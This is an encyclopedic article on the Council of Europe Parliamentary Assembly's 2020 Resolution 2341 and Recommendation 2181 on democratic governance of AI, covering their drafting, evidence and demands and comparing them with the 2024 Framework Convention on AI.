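# Council of Europe Parliamentary Assembly Resolution 2341 and Recommendation 2181 (2020) on the democratic governance of artificial intelligence

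## How the Assembly came to call for a treaty on AI, 2019 to October 2020

Resolution 2341 and Recommendation 2181 are two texts on artificial intelligence (AI) that the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (the Assembly, or PACE) adopted on 22 October 2020. In the resolution, *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence*, members set out what a binding legal instrument on AI ought to contain. In the recommendation, a shorter text with the same title, they asked governments to support such an instrument, "possibly in the form of a convention". The texts are known mostly because the Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It is less clear how much credit the Assembly can claim for the convention, since governments had begun looking into a treaty well over a year before the vote.

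The Council of Europe is an intergovernmental human rights organisation based in Strasbourg. In 2020 it had 47 member states, including all 27 members of the European Union, which is a separate organisation. It works largely through treaties, the best known of which is the European Convention on Human Rights. States outside the organisation can also ratify its conventions, as Marc Rotenberg noted in the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *COE Parliamentarians Call for Democratic Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

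The Assembly consists of members of the national parliaments. It debates and advises but cannot legislate. Decisions lie with the Committee of Ministers, made up of the member states' foreign ministers or their deputies. A resolution states the Assembly's own position, often with requests to the states. A recommendation makes a proposal to the Committee of Ministers, which has to reply. Leblanc's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe calls for international convention*, published by the news service Agence Europe, reported that the October resolution was going to the governments of the 47 member states and the recommendation to the Committee of Ministers. Neither kind of text creates legal duties. The Assembly had reason to pass both, because only governments can negotiate a treaty.

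### Work already under way

On 13 February 2019, the Committee of Ministers adopted a declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes. The ministers warned that people might no longer form opinions and make decisions independently of automated systems, and that machine learning tools could influence emotions and thoughts, sometimes subliminally. They encouraged states to legislate against illegitimate interference. Two weeks later, the Council of Europe and Finland, which then chaired the Committee of Ministers, held a conference in Helsinki on AI and human rights, which called for supervisory bodies and democratic oversight of the technology.

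On 17 May 2019, again in Helsinki, the foreign ministers agreed that AI was developing so fast that the organisation had to explore a legal framework for it, according to the Council of Europe's *Artificial intelligence* (2019). They told their deputies to examine the "feasibility and potential elements" of one. The deputies gave the job to a new body, the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), and approved its terms of reference on 11 September 2019. The Council of Europe's *Meeting of the Ministers' Deputies on 11 September 2019* (2019) gives the end of that year as the mandate's first expiry date, while the Council's *Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2019) gives 31 December 2021.

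CAHAI had to consult widely and determine whether a legal framework for the design, development and application of AI was feasible, and what it might contain. Its starting point was what the Council of Europe already required of its members on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its mandate did not include drafting a treaty.

Meanwhile, the Council of Europe issued non-binding guidance. Its Commissioner for Human Rights published recommendations on AI in May 2019, and on 8 April 2020 the Committee of Ministers adopted Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1 on the human rights impacts of algorithmic systems. Under its guidelines, governments should avoid breaching human rights when they use, develop or buy such systems, and should put laws and supervision in place to prevent and remedy violations by anyone, including companies. Rotenberg reported that in September 2020 the ministers approved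 CAHAI's progress report and asked CAHAI for a feasibility study. The Assembly called for a treaty in October 2020, before that study was finished.

### From motion to vote

The Assembly had adopted a recommendation on technological convergence, AI and human rights in 2017, and had later set up a sub-committee on AI. The 2020 texts began with a motion for a resolution, which the Assembly's Committee on Political Affairs and Democracy initiated on 9 April 2019. In PACE's motion *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence* (Doc. 14868, 10 April 2019), the committee warned of interference in elections, private power beyond democratic control and "digital authoritarianism". The Council of Europe was already considering a new legal instrument, and the committee also wanted the Assembly involved in the drafting from an early stage.

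That second motive also appears in PACE's *Standing Committee Minutes* (2020). Dame Cheryl Gillan, who chaired the committee, told colleagues that it had launched the report after an exchange of views with Jan Kleijssen, the Council of Europe official in charge of information society questions. Another member, Kox, recalled that the Assembly had decided in the same month, April 2019, to focus on finding subjects that needed new conventions, including AI.

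On 12 April the motion went back to the committee for a report. On 25 June the committee appointed Deborah Bergamini, an Italian member of the centre-right EPP/CD group, as rapporteur. A rapporteur prepares the report and the draft texts and gives the reasons for them in an explanatory memorandum under her own name.

The committee heard three experts on 2 October 2019, and PACE's *AI will be a determining factor for the future of humanity* (2019) summarises their remarks. Birgit Schippers, a politics lecturer in Belfast, warned that AI systems can be highly unjust and discriminatory towards people from vulnerable communities. Paul Nemitz, an adviser at the European Commission, wanted to move from discussion to regulation. He thought the clauses some states use to permit automated decisions were insufficient for such powerful programs. Yannick Meneceur, a Council of Europe staff member, was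 less alarmed and described a shift towards an internet democracy in which people mobilise and co-ordinate online.

A week later Bergamini raised the subject at a parliamentary meeting at the OECD, the Paris-based economic organisation. In Bergamini (2019), *Speech by Ms Deborah Bergamini*, she asked whether it was right for private algorithms to carry out public functions, and said, "We are already late." The committee heard from Dario Fumagalli, a privacy lawyer, in January 2020. The pandemic then moved meetings to video, and in May and June 2020 Bergamini spoke with Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, and with three members of Facebook's public policy staff in Brussels, about the ethical use of AI, the role of algorithms on social media and the need for regulation.

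The committee approved the draft resolution in September. Aravot's *PACE committee urges ‘democratic governance’ of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), dated 9 September, reprints the Assembly's press release. The final vote took place by videoconference on 22 October, in an "enlarged" Standing Committee that had replaced the Assembly's autumn session because of the pandemic. According to PACE's *‘Enlarged’ Standing Committee* (2020), every Assembly member could speak, but only the Standing Committee's roughly 60 members could vote on the Assembly's behalf.

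Reports of a unanimous vote refer to this last stage. PACE's *Establishing a ‘legally binding instrument’ for democratic governance of AI* describes the Standing Committee as "adopting unanimously" the resolution, and the minutes record 24 votes for, none against and no abstentions. The recommendation received 26 votes. Only about two dozen of the committee's roughly 60 members voted for each text, and the full Assembly never voted on either.

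Before the vote, a member named Kozhin wanted to delete paragraph 14, the list of what the instrument should contain, because he thought it interfered with CAHAI's mandate. Bergamini replied that the list gave political direction without binding CAHAI. The paragraph stayed, with minor wording changes. Sir Roger Gale accepted the need for a convention but warned against a one-size-fits-all text for 47 different countries, citing his experience with an earlier treaty on broadcasting. A good part of the debate was about the war between Armenia and Azerbaijan. Members from both countries kept returning to drones and missile strikes until Lord Foulkes complained that they had hijacked the session.

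Bergamini's was one of seven AI reports on the agenda that day. The other six dealt with policing and criminal justice, discrimination, brain-computer interfaces, health care, labour markets and autonomous vehicles. The Assembly's own list and PACE's leaflet *Artificial Intelligence*, which gives the number of each adopted text, both include seven, though Leblanc counted five.

### The diagnosis and its evidence

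The explanatory memorandum to Bergamini (2020), *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence*, gives the reasons for the two texts. Her account of the harm to democracy draws largely on studies by Catelijne Muller and by Kevin Körner of Deutsche Bank Research, along with contributions from experts and committee members. She used "AI" to mean, roughly, computer systems that take in data and process it with statistical algorithms to reach set goals, so her examples are news feeds, advertising, facial recognition and risk scoring.

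Bergamini started from access to information. She argued that democracy needs informed citizens who meet people with other views, and that algorithms that pick content to suit each user's tastes cut them off from those views. She noted that most public discussion concerned content moderation, or how well platforms find and remove posts that break their rules. She was more troubled by "content-shaping" algorithms, which decide what each person sees. A platform that claims to leave speech alone still chooses which posts go viral, and since it earns money from engagement, she assumed that it will promote misinformation whenever it engages people.

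Her main evidence was an internal Facebook figure that 64% of all extremist group joins came from the company's recommendation tools. Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020) reported it in *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*, a Wall Street Journal article published on 26 May 2020, around the time of Bergamini's talks with the company. They had seen the figure in a 2016 presentation by Monica Lee, a Facebook sociologist, who also found that most of the joining came through two features, "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover". In the same presentation, Lee reported that extremist content was thriving in more than a third of large German political groups on the platform. Most of these groups were private or secret, and a small set of hyperactive users had outsized influence in them.

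Bergamini's text omits the German setting and the year, so a four-year-old internal slide reads like a current finding about Facebook as a whole. The omission matters less than it might, because other employees told the reporters that the problem was not unique to Germany or to groups. Facebook replied that it had learned a lot since 2016 and was "not the same company". It later announced that these tools would no longer recommend political groups, according to Mozilla's *The majority of extremist group joins on Facebook*.

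The figure is strong evidence that platforms actively steer people, because it comes from the company's own researcher and runs against the company's interest. But it is a share of joins, so it does not show how many people joined, or whether joining changed what they believed or how they voted. It also concerns group recommendations, while Bergamini used it to support a wider point about which posts spread. The same article had better evidence for that point, such as a 2018 slide warning that Facebook's algorithms "exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness". Horwitz and Seetharaman were themselves cautious about the largest claim, that AI drives polarisation, noting that surveys show Americans drifting apart well before social media existed.

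Bergamini had less evidence on targeted manipulation and elections. She described how campaigns can profile voters psychologically, send each one tailored messages and adjust their approach in real time. Her main example was the 2016 US presidential election. She reported accusations that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica helped Donald Trump by spreading content against Hillary Clinton, and that some news aggregators and mainstream media favoured Clinton. She called the interference "alleged" and did not estimate how many votes it may have changed.

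On civil rights, she makes the legal argument that predictive systems trained on biased records can entrench old inequities and so threaten the protection from discrimination in Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Facial recognition in public places removes the anonymity of a crowd, so people may stay away from demonstrations, and those who fear that an automated recruiter will read their data may keep their opinions to themselves. She presents most of these harms as possibilities. Lacroix, the rapporteur on discrimination, gave firmer cases in the October debate, saying that error-ridden fraud detection systems in Australia and the United Kingdom had wiped out 360 million euros in social benefits.

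A further concern was the power of a few large companies, which own the algorithms and the data and put shareholders first. As governments come to rely on them for policing, border control and intelligence, public duty becomes harder to separate from private interest. Bergamini accused platforms both of censoring lawful opinions that their owners dislike and of taking no responsibility for hate speech. Both can be true of the same company, but a rule against one can easily make the other worse, and she did not address that difficulty.

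She also warned that governments can use cameras combined with face, voice and motion recognition to follow individuals through the streets, and that tools for managing traffic or crowds can also predict where a protest will form.

Bergamini turned last to the delegation of political decisions to machines. People tend to accept what an automated system produces, even when nobody can reconstruct how it reached the result, and citizens who get used to this stop asking whose interests and values shaped a decision. She concluded that humans who have democratic legitimacy and bear legal responsibility must continue to set political goals.

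To show that the danger was real, she cited a 2019 survey as finding that a quarter of Europeans would prefer AI to politicians for policy decisions. The question in that survey, *European Tech Insights 2019* from the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Spain, did not mention politicians. In it, 25% of respondents were somewhat or totally in favour of "letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions" about the running of their country, but they could favour that and still want politicians to make the other decisions.

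The comparison with politicians was added afterwards. It appears in the survey's own summary, which describes people who would rather have an AI than politicians make policy, and then in the headline of IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*. The wording in the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) is almost identical to Bergamini's, including the remark that this "mindset" probably comes from mistrust of politicians.

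The survey's headline figure of a quarter is uncertain. The researchers questioned 2,576 members of a paid online panel, aiming for 300 per country, and stated a margin of error of 3%, but the margin for a random sample of 300 is nearer 6 points. The published country results range from 19% in Portugal to 43% in the Netherlands and average 29%. Only Portugal is below the headline figure, and the survey report does not explain the gap. *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025), from the Center for the Governance of Change, which also ran the 2019 survey, reported signs of growing distrust of automation where care, judgment or responsibility is involved. The 2019 survey does show that a sizeable minority was open to machines taking important public decisions, but not that a quarter of Europeans had given up on politicians.

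## What the two texts demand, and the reasons given

The first nine paragraphs of Resolution 2341 mostly summarise the diagnosis of harm, and the demands start at paragraph 10. There the Assembly calls companies' voluntary ethical principles "inadequate and insufficient tools to regulate AI", since they do not necessarily lead to democratic oversight and accountability. In paragraph 11 it asks for a "cross-cutting" framework that would cover AI in every field and rest on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it wants citizens and the big AI companies involved in the work. It claims a "pioneering role" for the Council of Europe in paragraph 12. In paragraph 13 it welcomes CAHAI and asks the participating states to work towards a legally binding instrument, with sectoral instruments to complement it "where necessary".

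The Assembly set out what the instrument should contain in paragraph 14, without waiting for CAHAI's feasibility study. The instrument should guarantee that AI complies with the Council of Europe's existing standards and provide for five ethical principles. It should also seek to maximise AI's benefits for democracy, of which the Assembly listed seven, including more accountable government, less corruption and ways for citizens to take part in politics remotely.

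In the rest of paragraph 14, members wanted provisions against the misuse of AI to disrupt democracy, for example through election interference, personalised political targeting or the amplification of misinformation, or by "eroding individual and societal critical thinking" and "contributing to rising populism". They also wanted limits on how far states and companies can use AI to control people, safeguards against the concentration of data and power in a few companies, and democratic oversight of what those companies do.

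Some of these items would be easier to enforce as treaty clauses than others. Courts have applied human rights standards for decades, so a duty to respect them when using AI would be fairly ordinary law. A government's duty to make democracy "more direct" would probably be very hard to enforce in court.

In paragraph 15 the Assembly asked for an "independent and proactive oversight mechanism" to guarantee compliance. This would need a body with technical, legal and ethical expertise that can follow new technology and judge its risks. In paragraph 16, on algorithms and social media platforms, the Assembly wanted more openness about why an algorithm shows what it shows, more control for users over how algorithms shape what they see, and tighter privacy rules to limit the data algorithms can exploit. It also wanted to "urge" platforms to check systematically how their algorithms affect human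 rights, and to "consider" an independent expert body to oversee them. The Assembly did not specify who should do these five things, whether they belong in the treaty, or how the expert body would relate to the oversight body in paragraph 15.

In paragraph 4.1 of Recommendation 2181 the Assembly asked the Committee of Ministers to support a binding instrument, possibly a convention, taking into account the elements in the resolution. In paragraph 4.2 it asked them to ensure that the instrument covers the whole life cycle of AI systems, addresses all stakeholders and includes mechanisms for its implementation. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so each would have to impose duties on companies in its own law to reach "all stakeholders". A duty on governments to report periodically would arguably satisfy the request for implementation mechanisms, which is looser than paragraph 15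 of the resolution.

The committee's draft and the final text differ in dozens of small places, but none of the differences changes a demand. For example, provisions against "possibilities" of misuse became provisions against "risks", and "a few big private actors" became "a few major private companies". Most of these changes look like language editing after the vote, because the provisional version of Bergamini's resolution that the Italian Senate printed in November 2020 still has the committee's wording. One edit sharpened the tone. The draft called self-regulation "not adequate and sufficient", which could mean that voluntary codes are adequate but not sufficient, and the final wording rules out that reading. Bergamini's memorandum had argued only that such codes "cannot be the only tools".

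### Five principles and a scale of safeguards

The appendix to Bergamini's report defines the five principles. Transparency means that a person can understand how a system works and how it produces its results. Justice and fairness covers non-discrimination, impartiality, consistency and respect for diversity, as well as a way for people to challenge a system's results and obtain redress. Responsibility means that a human being must be legally liable for any decision that affects individual rights and freedoms. Safety and security means that systems withstand outside interference and do not perform unintended actions. Privacy requires systems that process personal data to comply with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Council of Europe's own data protection convention, wherever these apply.

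The list closely matches the principles already most common in the field. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena of ETH Zurich reviewed 84 sets of guidelines in *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (2019). They found transparency in 73 of them, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and "non-maleficence" (avoiding harm) in 60 each, and privacy in 47. The appendix has safety and security where they have non-maleficence. Private companies had written 19 of the 84 documents, more than any other type of issuer. The Assembly evidently had little objection to the content of company codes, but it wanted much the same principles to have legal force.

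Giving these five principles legal force is hard because people who agree on the words disagree about what they require. On transparency, Jobin and colleagues found that some guidelines call for disclosure of source code, while others call for disclosure of how data is used or of a system's limitations. Bergamini acknowledged such disagreements, but her definitions are broad enough to fit most of the competing views. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2024) named the same five principles again in its opinion on the draft convention.

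The appendix also describes AI more fully than the working definition in the previous section. People may write a system's rules, or the computer may derive them from massive datasets, which is machine learning. Humans cannot always understand the resulting algorithms, which are therefore called "black boxes". Bergamini added that all current AI was "narrow", or dedicated to a single defined task. That was a common view in 2020, but it no longer holds now that one model can write, program and analyse images.

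The appendix's most useful idea is that safeguards should grow with a system's potential impact on the public interest and on individual rights. A voluntary company charter might be enough for the least sensitive uses, while the most sensitive would need binding legal standards. Every level would have some independent oversight, and designers would have to build ethics in from the start, with a human rights impact assessment. A system's place on the scale depends on its "intended and foreseeable uses", which are much harder to list for a general-purpose model than for a recruitment tool.

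The scale also explains how the Assembly could reject self-regulation as a general answer and still leave it a role. But the scale remained in the appendix, and neither adopted text defines AI or ranks its uses by risk.

### Can company codes secure accountability?

Bergamini saw some value in ethics codes because they give people inside and outside a company a shared language and a standard for judging its actions later. But she objected that nobody can hold a company to them.

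For this she relied on the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, quoting its judgement that existing frameworks "are not capable of ensuring accountability". She dated the report to 2019, but the quotation comes from *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018), published in December 2018. Much of her discussion of company ethics, including her favourable remarks about codes, follows the same report almost word for word, so her chapter adds little independent support for the AI Now view.

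She also left out its best evidence. Whittaker and colleagues cited an experiment in which telling engineers to consider their professional association's code of ethics had no observed effect on their decisions, compared with a control group. They also described how Google promised in its 2018 AI principles not to pursue technologies whose purpose contravenes human rights. Within months, journalists revealed that the company was developing a censored search engine for China. Human rights organisations called this a breach of the principles but had no procedure for enforcing them.

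Bergamini's example was Google's ethics board. In Walker (2019), *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, the company announced a council of eight outside experts on 26 March 2019, with four meetings planned for that year. On 4 April it added a note that the council could not function "in the current environment" and that the company was ending it. Bergamini attributed the closure to controversy over the appointments. The episode shows that a company can abolish its own ethics board whenever it likes, but it is a rather weak test of whether such boards work, because this one lasted nine days and could only have given advice.

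A better example came in February 2025, when Google dropped its promises not to design AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). The promises were part of the 2018 principles that Bergamini cited. Google needed only to update a web page, whereas a government that wants to repeal a law or leave a treaty has to do so in public and usually has to win a vote.

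The Assembly also wrote in the recommendation that "soft-law instruments" in general, which include non-binding government guidance, had proved insufficient, along with self-regulation. The evidence for this broader claim is thinner. Bergamini's examples of failure all concern companies, and the Committee of Ministers' guidelines on algorithmic systems were only six months old when the Assembly voted.

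Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had set out a rival view in January 2020. Bergamini summarised his Financial Times article as a call for tailored rules in areas such as self-driving cars and health technology. In a Brussels speech the same month, reported by Drozdiak (2020) in *A.I. needs to be regulated*, Pichai said that the GDPR and medical device rules were already strong foundations for some uses, while self-driving cars would need new regulation.

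His position was closer to the Assembly's than her summary suggests. ITPro's *Google CEO says it's time to regulate AI* quotes him as writing that regulation can provide "broad guidance while allowing for tailored implementation in different sectors". This is close to the Assembly's idea of a general instrument with sectoral ones where necessary. Fox Business' *Alphabet CEO backs temporary ban on facial-recognition* adds that he wanted governments to align their rules and agree on core values. In *Recommendations for Regulating AI*, an undated policy paper, Google concedes that self-regulation "is not enough".

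The disagreement is over where binding rules should start. Google's paper gives the fuller argument for starting with sectors, because no country has a single law for mathematics or biology, and a health regulator is better placed than a general AI body to judge a medical device. Whittaker and colleagues, Bergamini's main authority on accountability, agree. Their first recommendation is to expand the powers of sector-specific agencies, because a national AI safety body would struggle to acquire the expertise each field requires. Bergamini did not mention this recommendation, although it counts against the single "highly competent body" in paragraph 15.

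The Assembly still has a good reply, though Bergamini did not make it. Sectoral regulation works where a sector already has a regulator, as medicine and aviation do. The harms that most worried her come from news feeds, recommendation systems and political advertising, and few countries in 2020 had an authority responsible for their effects on public debate. The case for a general instrument is therefore strongest for the subject of her report and weaker for self-driving cars. Members did not have to choose between the two approaches, since several other AI reports on that day's agenda dealt with single sectors.

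### The case for acting before deployment

Bergamini's other main argument is that oversight must begin *ex ante*, before deployment. She predicted that without independent oversight, large technology companies would continue "business as usual" and most states would let them, accepting violations in pursuit of a vital interest. She agreed that sanctions are important, but thought a body that could only impose penalties afterwards would fail, because big companies can afford the fines "no matter the amount" and the damage is often very difficult to undo once a technology is in use.

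Later figures support her on the fines actually imposed. Proton, which sells privacy software, calculated that the 2025 privacy and competition fines of Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Amazon totalled $7.8 billion. The four could pay that from about 28 days of free cash flow, according to TechRadar's *Big Tech needs less than a month to pay off*. Proton has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the scale is right. Alphabet alone had revenue of $403 billion that year (Fortune, 2026), about fifty times the four companies' combined fines.

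"No matter the amount" is still an exaggeration. If fines are too small to deter anyone, legislators can set them as high as they like, and regulators can also order a company to change its conduct. So the argument for acting beforehand depends almost entirely on irreversibility.

An unlawful system can evidently be withdrawn after release. EPIC's *U.S. Regulators Order Algorithm and Data Deletion in Settlement with Weight Watchers* (2022) recounts that in 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo app company Everalbum to delete the algorithms it had built from customers' photos without their consent. The law firm Mintz (2024) reports that the company had ninety days to comply and confirmed the deletion in January 2022, and that the regulator has since used the same remedy in three more settlements. But deleting a system does not help a person who lost a job because of it. The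 remedy for that would usually be compensation, which nobody can provide to an electorate for a manipulated vote.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes a similar distinction. It says that policymakers have often preferred penalties after the event, but that prevention is justified where a harm is too large for anyone to pay for afterwards. Serious interference in a national election plausibly meets that test, unlike a single biased loan decision. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) attributes a more general argument to scholars including Matthew Scherer, which is that even if an AI system may be hard to control once it exists, its development is no harder to direct in advance.

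The main objection is that regulators cannot foresee every harm. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated risk classifications miss harms that emerge only in real use, so victims also need liability rules and compensation. Bergamini could easily accept this, since the third principle in paragraph 14 already includes liability and remedies, but it means prior approval could never replace them.

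Google and Bergamini differ more over who should assess a system's risks than over when. In its policy paper, Google calls a documented risk assessment "reasonable" before any launch, but wants the organisation deploying the system to carry it out, since only that organisation knows the context of use. Bergamini wanted an independent body to evaluate the risks.

The adopted texts are also vaguer about timing than her argument is. The term *ex ante* appears only in the memorandum. The resolution uses "proactive", which could equally describe a body that inspects systems on its own initiative once they are in use. A government could therefore support paragraph 15 in full and still oppose any check before deployment.

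### What the texts leave open

The Assembly wanted the oversight mechanism to be independent and also to involve "all relevant stakeholders". It had named the major AI companies as stakeholders in paragraph 11, but did not say whether they would sit on the body that supervises them or only give evidence to it. It also did not settle whether the body would be national or international, who would appoint it, or whether it could block a system, impose a fine or only publish an opinion. According to Bergamini, most states prefer to look away, but states would have to negotiate these powers and pay for the body.

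Several of the dangers in paragraph 14 also lack definitions that a court could apply. The memorandum describes echo chambers as part of a process that leaves people in "intellectual isolation", but a law would need a way to measure isolation and a point at which it becomes excessive. "Populism" is even harder to define, because politicians use the word mainly about their opponents. An authority told to limit AI's contribution to populism would have to decide which movements are populist, which is hard to reconcile with the pluralism that the Assembly wanted AI to promote.

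The word "misused" is also a problem. The Assembly asked for provisions against the misuse of AI to disrupt democracy, which fits a campaign that floods voters with false stories. Read strictly, the clause would not cover echo chambers, which worried Bergamini most. By her account, these arise because platforms rank posts for engagement, without anyone intending to harm democracy.

Resolution 2341 contains the same tension over censorship as Bergamini's diagnosis. Members complain of automated censorship in paragraphs 7 and 8, but in paragraph 14 they ask for limits on the spread of misinformation. The best way to reconcile the two is to distinguish hosting from promotion. Paragraph 14 refers to "amplifying" misinformation, so a law could leave a false post online and restrict only the platform's recommendation of it. The difficulty remains because someone must still decide which posts are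 false, and a platform that quietly hides a post is also "controlling and filtering information flows", in the words of paragraph 8. The first two measures in paragraph 16, openness about ranking and more choice for users, avoid the problem because nobody has to rule on what is true.

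## From the governments' reply to the Framework Convention, 2021 to 2024

The Committee of Ministers answered Recommendation 2181 on 7 July 2021, more than eight months after the Assembly's vote. In their five-paragraph reply (Doc. 15346), the ministers' deputies agreed that regulating AI for the sake of democratic governance was "a major concern". On the treaty, they only quoted decisions that the ministers had already taken in Hamburg on 21 May.

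In Hamburg, the ministers gave priority to a legal framework that would follow the Council of Europe's standards and be "conducive to innovation". They told their deputies to examine all the options but to focus on a "possible" binding "transversal" instrument, which would apply across all sectors. Additional instruments, binding or not, could deal with particular sectors. The ministers wanted negotiations on the transversal instrument to start by May 2022.

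The Assembly had proposed this structure in Resolution 2341, so it got the form of instrument it wanted, or at least a strong hint of it. The ministers added the phrase about innovation themselves. They did not take up the Assembly's request that the instrument address all stakeholders and include mechanisms for its implementation. Nor did they mention election interference, the power of large companies or an oversight body. The closest they came to social media was a reference to a declaration on media and freedom of expression from a conference in Nicosia that June.

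The ministers gave a fuller answer to another of the October 2020 recommendations, in the Council of Europe's *Preventing discrimination caused by the use of artificial intelligence* (2021). They cited the same Hamburg decisions, but had also sent the recommendation to three expert committees, including CAHAI, for possible comments, and promised to bear it in mind. The reply to Recommendation 2181 contains no such promise and reads more like a progress report.

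### Two committees and several drafts

By then CAHAI had finished its feasibility study, which it adopted on 17 December 2020, eight weeks after the Assembly's vote, at an online meeting of more than 200 people. Rik Daems, the Assembly's president, and a Microsoft vice-president were among the opening speakers, according to the Council of Europe's *The feasibility study on AI legal framework adopted by the CAHAI* (2020).

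In its *Feasibility Study* (2020), CAHAI concluded that the Council of Europe should develop a legal response to fill gaps in existing law. It wanted a broad definition of AI, not tied to any one technique, because a precise one would soon be obsolete. Inside Privacy's *The Council of Europe Publishes Feasibility Study on Developing a Legal Instrument* summarises the proposal as a mixture of binding and non-binding instruments, which the ministers chose to focus on in Hamburg five months later.

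CAHAI adopted its final paper, on the possible elements of a legal framework, in December 2021. The Committee of Ministers then instructed a successor body, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), to draft a framework convention, according to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). CAI met ten times between April 2022 and March 2024. Its members were the 46 states that remained in the Council of Europe after Russia left. The European Union and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Mexico, also took part, and 68 representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers.

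Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic member, observed the talks for the Assembly and describes them in her report, the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2024). She could submit written comments and speak in plenary meetings, but only potential parties to the treaty could join the drafting group, which met before the plenary. That group settled the dispute over private companies at the last moment, leaving the plenary no time for a proper debate.

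Several provisions disappeared or became weaker during drafting. According to Ævarsdóttir, the drafts of January and December 2023 had a provision on health and the environment and a reference to human review of automated decisions. Earlier versions also protected whistleblowers and had firmer wording on banning certain uses of AI. CAHAI's final paper had recommended both whistleblower protection and a right to human review in the public sector. In the final version, most of this survives only as suggestions in the explanatory report or a mention in the preamble.

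CAI approved the text at its meeting of 11 to 14 March 2024. The Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

### What the treaty contains

The Framework Convention binds every state that ratifies it, but it gives parties considerable freedom in how they comply. Many of its obligations require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government whose existing laws already meet them need not pass new ones. The explanatory report also states that the drafters did not intend to create new human rights. They wanted states to apply their existing obligations to AI.

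The table below compares the main demands in Resolution 2341 with the treaty text, which is annexed to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the signing* (2024). The results apply to AI systems used by public authorities, except in the rows about companies.

| What the Assembly wanted in 2020 | What the treaty contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A binding, cross-cutting instrument | Binding duties for the whole life cycle of AI systems, with an exception for most research before release (Articles 1 and 3) | Met |
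| Five ethical principles | An article on each, in general terms (Articles 8 to 12) | Met |
| Remedies | Information for affected people, a way to complain, and effective remedies where existing obligations require them (Articles 14 and 15) | Met |
| Assessment of risks and impacts | Repeated assessment, with testing before first use "where appropriate" (Article 16) | Met |
| Protection of democratic processes | Measures that "seek to" protect them, with no mention of elections or political targeting (Article 5) | Partly met |
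| Rules for private companies | A duty to address the risks they create, by means that each party chooses (Article 3) | Partly met |
| Limits on the use of AI to control people | General duties on human rights and privacy, which cover policing but need not cover national security and do not cover defence (Articles 3, 4 and 11) | Partly met |
| Independent and proactive oversight | National oversight bodies, and reports to a conference of the parties (Articles 23, 24 and 26) | Partly met |
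| Use of AI to improve democracy | A reference to opportunities in the preamble, but no duty | Absent |
| Safeguards against concentrated company power | No provision | Absent |

The treaty's provisions on risk assessment come close to Bergamini's argument for acting before deployment, and the explanatory report uses her term *ex ante*. But parties may leave the assessment to whoever builds or runs the system, as Google had preferred.

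The Assembly had also wanted oversight that would "guarantee" compliance, but neither the national nor the international arrangements in the convention would do so. Article 26 requires national oversight bodies to work independently and to have the powers, expertise and resources they need, much like the "highly competent body" of 2020. However, the drafters accept oversight functions "embedded within particular government bodies", and a party can simply designate regulators it already has. The only international body is the Conference of the Parties, made up of representatives of the governments concerned. It can examine problems and make recommendations, but these are not binding, and the treaty sets no schedule for its meetings.

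Resolution 2341 does not mention national security or defence, so the exemptions contradict it only by implication. They still matter because governments could justify some of the surveillance Bergamini described, such as following individuals through the streets, on grounds of national security. A party must still respect international human rights law in its national security work, and the treaty still covers ordinary law enforcement. The drafters took the wording of the defence exemption from the Council of Europe's Statute, which puts national defence outside the organisation's remit.

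Nothing in the treaty really addresses the concentration of power in companies. The drafters explain that it "does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects" of AI. The explanatory report comes closest, remarking that governments should consider "power asymmetries" when they assess the effects of AI. Even a party that applies every article to private companies has no duty under the treaty to limit how much data or influence one company may hold.

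### An election campaign under both texts

To illustrate the difference, suppose that a consulting firm working for a candidate buys data on two million voters and sorts the voters by personality. In the last week of the campaign, it has a language model write a different message to each one.

The Assembly had this kind of campaign in mind in 2020, when it listed "personalised political targeting" and "shaping voters' political behaviours" among the risks that the instrument should prevent or limit. If governments had written its list into a treaty, the firm would also have faced rules on transparency and privacy, a human being would have been liable for decisions that affected voters' rights, and an independent body would have checked compliance. It is less clear exactly what would have been illegal, because the Assembly did not say whether states should ban such targeting, restrict the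 data behind it or only require the firm to disclose it. The Assembly separately demanded democratic oversight of "major" companies, which would probably not have covered a small consultancy.

The state's obligations under the treaty depend first on who hired the firm. If a ministry had hired it to run a public information campaign, the state would have to apply the whole treaty to the firm's work. A candidate is not normally a public authority, so Article 3 lets the state choose between applying the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors and taking "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks they create. The state must declare which it will do.

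A state that picks the first option must have measures that seek to protect voters' ability "to freely form opinions". It also needs suitable transparency requirements, including on identifying AI-generated content, as well as data protection, risk management and an oversight body. If voters can reply to the messages and a chatbot answers, the state should also seek to ensure that they know this. These duties fall on the state and would apply to the firm only through national law.

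Even then, the treaty does not require the state to stop the campaign. The drafters note that Article 5 does not change existing standards on freedom of expression, for example on political advertising. A country that permits micro-targeting could probably continue to do so after ratifying the treaty and applying it in full to companies.

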